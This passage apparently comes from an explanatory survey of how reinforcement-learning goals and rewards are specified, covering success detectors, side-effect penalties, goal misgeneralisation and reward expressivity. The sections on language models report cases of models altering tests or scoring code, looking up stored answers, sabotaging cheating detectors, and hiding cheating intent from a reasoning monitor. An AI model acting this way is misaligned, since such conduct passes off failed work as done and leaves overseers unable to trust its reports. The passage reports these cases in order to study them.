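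A value function learns to predict this total from the images and the instruction. An action is labeled "good" if it leads to a sufficiently better result than the value function predicted, and "bad" otherwise. The policy receives this label as an extra input while it learns to produce actions. After training, the robot always runs with the label set to "good". This is close to conditioning on success, but each action has its own label instead of sharing one for the whole attempt.

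The method more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on the hardest laundry task and on espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. The labels were not the only cause, since people also took over during some attempts to correct mistakes. But having people label the attempts makes it easy to change the desired outcome. In one test, the researchers counted a folded shirt as a success only if its collar faced up. A person can apply such a rule immediately, without the new examples a classifier would need.

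Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid success labels in *PRTS* by using contrastive learning with written instructions as goals. They assume that a recorded demonstration reaches its goal at the end, so they give each step a weight of γᵏ, where k is the number of steps remaining. With γ = 0.9, the weight ten steps before the end is 0.35. The assumption is reasonable for expert demonstrations, but it relies on whoever selected the recordings having already judged them successful. If a failed recording were included, the model would learn to treat its outcome as fulfilling the instruction.

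### Programmed checks for language models

When the task is to answer a question or write software, a program can often check whether the model succeeded. It compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with a stored one, or runs tests on the model's code. Methods such as MaxRL and GRPO then make successful attempts more likely. The stated outcome is that the check passes, which is close but not identical to what people want.

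Some of the difference is ordinary detector error. A strict comparison rejects "0.5" if the stored answer is "1/2", and a random guess on a multiple-choice question with four options passes one time in four. Tests also check only a sample of what a program should do. If a sorting program is tested on only three lists, a program that stores the sorted versions of those lists passes without being able to sort anything. A programmer would never write such a program by accident, but training can produce one because it reinforces any program that passes.

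A correct answer can also come with false reasons. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models with 2 to 32 billion parameters that answer questions about images. In one example, the model gives the right answer about a chart but makes up the visual evidence for it. A check of the answer alone gives this response full reward, so training may reinforce the invented evidence along with the answer.

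Models also tamper with checks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that leading models sometimes altered tests or scoring code, or looked up stored answers, instead of solving the programming and research tasks they were given. They did this much more often when they could see how the scoring worked.

Reward hacking is hard to count when honest solutions also pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark from 2025, changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. An honest solution then fails, so every pass is reward hacking. Leading models often passed, and more capable ones tended to pass more often. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated the problem but made legitimate work harder, because programmers and models both use tests to find mistakes. Letting the model read the tests but not edit them was a compromise. Clear instructions to stop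 when the tests conflict with the task also helped, as did giving the model a way to report the conflict.

In November 2025, Anthropic studied the wider effects of this kind of cheating. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training process that they knew could be exploited. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. Preventing the cheating avoided this wider misbehaviour. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting also largely avoided it, although the model still cheated on the tasks.

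Another approach is to monitor the model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. This works only as long as the monitor's output is not used as a reward, because the monitor is itself a detector and the model would then have an incentive to evade it. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and continued to cheat.

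### Interference and hand-written rewards

A program that stores the answers to three tests exploits a weak check, and adding more tests makes this harder. A program that edits the tests, or makes the testing software report success before the tests have run, interferes with the observation. Adding more tests has no effect on this kind of cheating. To prevent it, the designer has to run the tests where the model cannot change them.

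Suppose a robot has to grasp a cup, and a classifier judges whether it has succeeded from the image of an overhead camera. If the gripper blocks the camera's view of the cup, the image is the same whether the gripper is holding the cup or hovering above it, so even a better classifier cannot tell the two cases apart. Retraining on the agent's own states doesn't help either. If the robot often hovers above the cup, the classifier learns to give all such images a low score, including those of real grasps. A second camera or a touch sensor would solve the problem, at least until the robot finds a position where the combined readings also match those of a real grasp.

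Methods without a separate detector have this weakness too. An agent whose goal is an image tries to bring about that image, and it might do so without achieving the intended outcome.

Hand-written rewards share some of these problems, depending on where their inputs come from.

| Problem | Hand-written reward in a simulator | Hand-written reward on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Detector error | None if the code reads the true state | Yes, when sensors or software estimate the state |
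| Pressure towards errors | Yes, towards mistakes in the formula | Yes, towards mistakes in the formula and the estimates |
| Interference | Only if the agent can alter the code or the stored state | Yes, through the sensors |

The agent that rode its bicycle in circles exploited a flaw in the reward formula. The program measured the bicycle's movement correctly, but the formula rewarded the wrong thing. A success detector would have removed that loophole, because a bicycle circling near its starting point has not reached its destination. But on a real bicycle, the detector would need a camera or a position sensor, which would introduce its own errors.

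A formula is also easier to inspect than a neural network. A few lines of arithmetic exposed the circling loophole on the three-by-three grid. Nobody can check a network with billions of parameters that way, so the designer has to test it on examples. The drawer experiments suggest that these examples should come from the agent that will learn from the network, and that the designer should look at each type of failure separately.

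## What a stated outcome leaves out

Even if a success detector never makes a mistake and the agent cannot interfere with it, the agent can still cause harm on its way to the outcome, because an outcome describes only part of what the designer wants.

### A vase on the shortest route

A robot starts at the left end of the bottom row in a grid with two rows of five cells. Its goal is the right end of that row, and a vase stands in the row's middle cell. Driving straight takes four steps and breaks the vase, while going around it through the top row takes six. If each step multiplies the value of arriving by 0.99, the direct route is worth 0.99⁴ = 0.961 and the detour 0.99⁶ = 0.941, so the robot breaks the vase. Without a discount, both routes are worth 1 and the robot has no reason to prefer either.

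The designer can fix this by adding the vase to the goal, so that the robot must end up in the right-hand corner with the vase intact. The direct route then no longer reaches the goal, and the robot takes the detour. But the designer has to think of the vase first, because the robot is free to change any feature of the final state that the goal doesn't list. The next room may contain other things to protect, such as a laptop cable or a sleeping cat.

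A goal that specifies the whole final state, such as a photograph of the room, also fixes things that don't matter or that the robot should leave alone. If someone is sitting on the sofa in the photograph, the robot has a reason to keep her there. Even a complete final state omits harm that leaves no trace, such as the robot driving at children who have to jump aside.

### Penalties for side effects

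Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, propose a remedy that doesn't require a list of objects. They argue that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

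Each future task i is to reach a particular goal state. F(i) is the probability of that task, which the researchers make equal for all goal states, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach the goal state from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, and β sets the weight of future tasks.

The vase grid has 19 possible states, ten robot positions with the vase broken and nine with it intact, because the robot can't stand where an intact vase is. Breaking the vase makes the nine intact states permanently unreachable. With any β above about 0.04, that loss outweighs the two steps that the direct route saves. A goal-conditioned critic can estimate the values in the formula, so an agent that already pursues many goals has most of what it needs to compute this reward.

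Krakovna and colleagues compared their reward with a simpler one, which rewards the agent for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per attempt in four small grid tasks.

| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two coins | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Return to start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Future tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
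| The same, with a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

In the box task, the agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box aside or, slightly faster, into a corner where the box stays stuck. The agent can't return to the starting state after either push, so the simpler reward gives it no reason to avoid the corner. The coins cause the same problem because they disappear when the agent collects them.

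In the sushi task, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a person who will eat it. Some future tasks become impossible once the dish is eaten, so an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible takes it off the belt. To prevent this interference, the researchers imagine a second agent that did nothing during the current task. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents could have completed it. It therefore gets no credit for saving the sushi, because the second agent could not complete the tasks that need it. The researchers proved that this comparison removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments.

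The starting point of the comparison also matters. Suppose the robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door again. If the comparison restarts at every step, the broken vase counts as the default as soon as the door is open, and the robot has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run the comparison from the beginning of the task.

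Their method still leaves choices to the designer. "Doing nothing" is hard to define for an agent without an idle action, such as a car at speed. Giving every state the same probability also means measuring damage by how many states become unreachable, regardless of their value to anyone. Breaking a cheap stool that can stand in fifty places can then count as more damage than breaking an heirloom that is either whole or broken.

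Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, try to infer what people care about from the condition of the room. People have lived in it, so its condition is evidence about their preferences. Suppose an owner who doesn't care about the vase would have broken it by now with probability 0.8, and an owner who does care would have broken it with probability 0.1. If both types are equally likely beforehand, finding the vase intact raises the probability that the owner cares from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%.

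The algorithm considers all the ways the person could have acted before the robot arrived. It looks for the reward function that best explains the current state, and adds this to the reward the designer specified. In a simulated room, the robot avoided a vase but drove over a carpet, because the room would have looked the same whatever the owner thought of carpets. In another test, one of two batteries was gone and a toy train was still running. The robot inferred that the owner wanted the train to run and put in the second battery. Methods that penalise change counted the use of the battery as a side effect.

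The inference fails if the vase stands where the owner never walks. An intact vase is then no evidence that the owner was careful, and the robot breaks it if its route passes that way. Shah and colleagues also assume that the robot knows how the environment works and has a list of relevant features, including the number of broken vases. Someone therefore still has to think of including vases in the list, but doesn't have to specify how much they matter.

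### Failures that end the attempt

Some harms, such as a fall or a collision, happen on the way to the goal and end the attempt. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, found that contrastive agents do not reliably avoid these harms, even though a robot that has fallen over can't stay at the goal. This happens because of how the agents choose positive examples.

If the robot falls after ten steps, the critic draws all its positive examples from those ten steps and gives them the same total weight as the hundreds of steps in a long attempt. If one action leads to a fall after ten steps and another keeps the robot upright for 500, the critic scores them equally as long as the robot spends the same share of its discounted remaining time at the goal, say half. The share of the discounted future that comes before the attempt ends, which the researchers call the survival mass,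 is 1 − γᴸ for an attempt that lasts L more steps. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.096 for the first action and 0.993 for the second, so the second action's true value is about ten times as high.

Li and colleagues train a small network to predict the survival mass, using only one bit of information about whether and when an attempt ended in failure. They add the logarithm of this prediction to the critic's score when training the policy. They also give short attempts less weight in the critic's loss. In 12 simulated tasks, their agents survived longer and on average spent more time at the goal than standard contrastive agents of the same depth. A humanoid walking to a target spent 266 of 1,000 steps there, compared with 22 for the standard agent. The share of attempts that reached the goal at all rose in seven tasks but fell in five, so some of the gain came from staying at the goal more safely after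 arriving.

With the correction, the penalty for a failure is exactly the future success it prevents. Suppose the robot can try to squeeze past the vase, but breaking it ends the attempt. The direct route is better if the chance of a collision is below 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. The robot would accept the same risk if a toddler stood in place of the vase. To make the robot more careful, the designer has to state how bad the failure is, which one bit cannot express.

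Breaking a vase doesn't normally end an attempt, and Li and colleagues list such harms as outside their method's scope. A designer could make the simulator stop whenever a vase breaks, but would then have to specify the vase explicitly, just as they would if they added it to the goal.

### Hidden causes in recorded data

An agent that learns from recordings can also misjudge how to reach a correctly stated outcome. This happens if something the agent can't observe influenced both the recorded action and its result, which statisticians call confounding. In the windy corridor described earlier, for example, only the demonstrator could feel the wind.

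Huang and colleagues tested how much this matters. In their version of the corridor, the short route takes about 13 steps and the safe one about 39. A standard contrastive agent took the short route and succeeded 51% of the time. An agent trained on their pessimistic assumptions always took the safe route and succeeded 92% of the time. In a second task, the shortcut crossed three patches of swamp, each with a 0.3 probability of trapping the robot. The standard agent succeeded 35% of the time, close to the 0.7³ = 34% chance of getting through all three patches. The pessimistic agent took the detour and always succeeded.

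More recordings from the same demonstrator would not help, because they would have the same gap. A robot that practised in the corridor itself would avoid this problem, since its choices can't depend on a wind it doesn't feel, but it would have to fall into the lava to learn. Huang and colleagues avoided this by supplementing the goal, which was not enough on its own, with examples of bad states, such as being in the lava. For a four-legged robot threatened by falling rocks, they also added recordings of forced crossings that ended in collisions, and the success rate rose from 63% to 82%.

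None of this is peculiar to goals. A reward-maximising agent that learned from the same recordings would overvalue the corridor for the same reason.

### What goals and rewards can express

Adding the vase to the goal also gives it unlimited priority. The robot would take a thousand-step detour to spare it, because arriving late still achieves the goal and breaking the vase does not. With a reward function, the designer can limit this priority. A penalty of 0.1 for breaking the vase, discounted like the reward for arriving, makes the robot go around as long as the detour takes no more than 14 steps. A reward function can also rank failures. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, point out that a task defined only as reaching a goal quickly does not distinguish an agent that walks into a fire from one that stays where it started.

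Rewards have limits too. Abel and colleagues study Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, action and next state. They consider three ways of defining a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they prove that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do.

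A smaller case shows why. A robot passes through two rooms in a fixed order and can switch on a lamp in each. Exactly one lamp should be on at the end, and the state records only which room the robot is in. The value of a policy is then the reward for its choice in the first room plus the discounted reward for its choice in the second. This means that

V(on, off) + V(off, on) = V(on, on) + V(off, off)

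If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward function exists for a known, finite environment and finds one if it does. They drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and nearly every setting they tried had some sets that no reward function could express. They proved that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even if no single reward function works in both.

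In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) reply by asking which conditions a person's preferences must meet for a Markov reward to capture them. They start from preferences over histories, the sequences of what the agent observes and does. Four of their five conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility. With these alone, a suitable reward always exists, but it may depend on the whole history. The fifth makes the reward Markov. It requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, so the step can't reverse a preference between them. The preferences in the lamp example violate this condition, because having switched on the first lamp reverses the preference about the second.

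Adding memory solves the lamp problem. If the state records which lamps are on, "exactly one lamp is on" is an ordinary goal, and a reward of 1 for ending in such a state expresses it just as well. The same method turns any goal that consists of a set of final states into a Markov reward, so such goals are no more expressive than rewards.

A limit on risk is harder to express. Suppose the vase may break in at most 1% of attempts, and within that limit the robot should be as fast as possible. A detour that never breaks the vase is then better than a short cut that breaks it 2% of the time. But choosing between them by coin toss breaks the vase 1% of the time and is faster on average than always taking the detour, so the coin toss is better than either. This violates the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with a third in the same proportion can't change which is preferred. Here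 the third option is the detour itself. Bowling and colleagues show that such constrained objectives can also violate continuity, another of the four axioms. No single reward function captures these objectives, even one with memory.

| Requirement | Set of final states as goal | Markov reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive with the vase intact | Yes | Yes |
| Spare the vase if the detour takes at most 14 steps | No | Yes |
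| If the goal is out of reach, at least break nothing | No | Yes |
| Exactly one lamp on | If the state records the lamps | If the state records the lamps |
| Break the vase in at most 1% of attempts | No | No |

Continuing tasks, such as patrolling a building, have no final state. Temporal logic formulas can describe these tasks with words such as "always" and "eventually", and they can also express tasks like the lamps without extra memory in the state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that in a deterministic environment a formula can't rank three policies as good, better and best, because each policy either satisfies the formula or doesn't. Rewards can express such a ranking easily. Neither temporal logic nor Markov reward can therefore express everything the other can, although *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel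 and Ho, 2026), a review of such goal languages, lists temporal logic as more expressive. Abel and Ho also stress that expressiveness is only one consideration, since Markov rewards are popular in large part because Bellman's equation allows efficient computation.

### Training that fits several goals

Even a complete specification may not determine what the agent learns to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was correct throughout, but getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in every training level. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent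 remains competent but pursues the wrong goal.

Success rates can hide the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and mostly picked up coins that happened to be in its way.

More varied training reduces the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the level afterwards. But the variation may have to be common. If the coin is somewhere else in only one level in a thousand, ignoring it lowers the average reward by at most 0.1%, and training may stop before correcting such a small loss. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead proposes minimising the agent's largest regret, the gap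 between its result and the best possible one in whichever level is worst for it. The loss from running past the coin then counts in full, however rare the level is. The paper proves that this objective rules out goal misgeneralisation. Current regret-based training methods don't always achieve the objective, but they were more robust than ordinary training in grid-based tests.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. An agent trained on red crosses could have learned to value red things, crosses or only red crosses, so they then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects to see which it chose. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape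 usually mattered more than colour.

Most of these agents were trained in two stages with different goals, and preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. Retraining an agent on a new stated goal therefore may not remove the old one. These agents were small networks in simple mazes, so their particular preferences may not carry over to other agents.

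If a robot is trained to reach its destination with a vase intact, but the vase always stands in the middle of the room, the robot may learn to avoid that spot rather than the vase. It could then break the vase once someone moves the vase elsewhere. Training on many different goals varies the robot's destination, but it teaches the robot about vases only if their positions vary too.

### The defence of stated outcomes

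Defenders of outcome-driven methods can reply that reward functions have most of these gaps too. A designer who forgets the vase when stating the goal would probably also forget it when writing a reward function, and a reward of 1 for arriving gives the same values of 0.961 and 0.941. Confounded recordings and goal misgeneralisation don't depend on whether the designer stated a goal or wrote a reward function.

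An outcome is also easier to state and check. To protect the vase, the designer adds one condition to the goal and doesn't need a number. With a reward function, the designer has to set a penalty, which must exceed about 0.02 in this room and more in a room with a longer detour. People often get such numbers wrong, as the trials of hand-written rewards showed. This advantage holds when a requirement is absolute, but it disappears when the designer wants to weigh the vase against time.

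In outcome-driven inference, the policy is a compromise between reaching the outcome and staying close to the action prior. If the prior comes from recordings of people, who nearly always walk around vases, the robot might avoid the vase even though the stated outcome doesn't mention it.

To test this on the grid, we treat the discount as a 1% chance of the attempt ending at each step, and suppose people take the detour 99% of the time. The odds in favour of the detour are 99 to 1 before we condition on success and 99 × 0.941/0.961, or about 97 to 1, afterwards. The robot breaks the vase in about 1% of attempts, whereas a robot that maximises its chance of success breaks it every time. The prior works well here because the direct route is only slightly more likely to succeed.

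A uniform prior over moves, as in ODAC, offers no such protection because it favours short routes. Each of the four moves has probability ¼, so each six-step detour is 16 times less likely than the direct route. Conditioned on success, the four detours together have a probability of only about 20% among these five routes, so the robot breaks the vase about four times out of five.

Even a good prior is not enough to preserve a norm when breaking it is much more likely to achieve the outcome. If the detour succeeds only 1% as often as the direct route, the 99-to-1 preference for the detour disappears and the robot breaks the vase about half the time. If only the direct route can succeed, the robot always breaks the vase. The preference also weakens when inference is repeated, with each posterior policy becoming the next prior. The odds in favour of the detour shrink by about 2% per round, and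 after 229 rounds the robot is more likely to break the vase than to spare it.

The prior also depends on the data it comes from. People's recorded movements don't show whether they would avoid a vase that stands where they never walk, and Shah and colleagues' method failed in this case. A network that learned the prior from rooms with the vase in the middle could also misgeneralise when the vase is elsewhere. And if the people could see something the robot can't, copying their habits may be unsafe.

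A reward-maximising agent can also use this prior through a KL penalty, as language models do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the grid, the 99-to-1 preference has the same effect as subtracting log 99, or about 4.6, from the log-probability of success on the direct route. This is a penalty for breaking the vase, but the designer obtained it from recordings of people without having to think of the vase.
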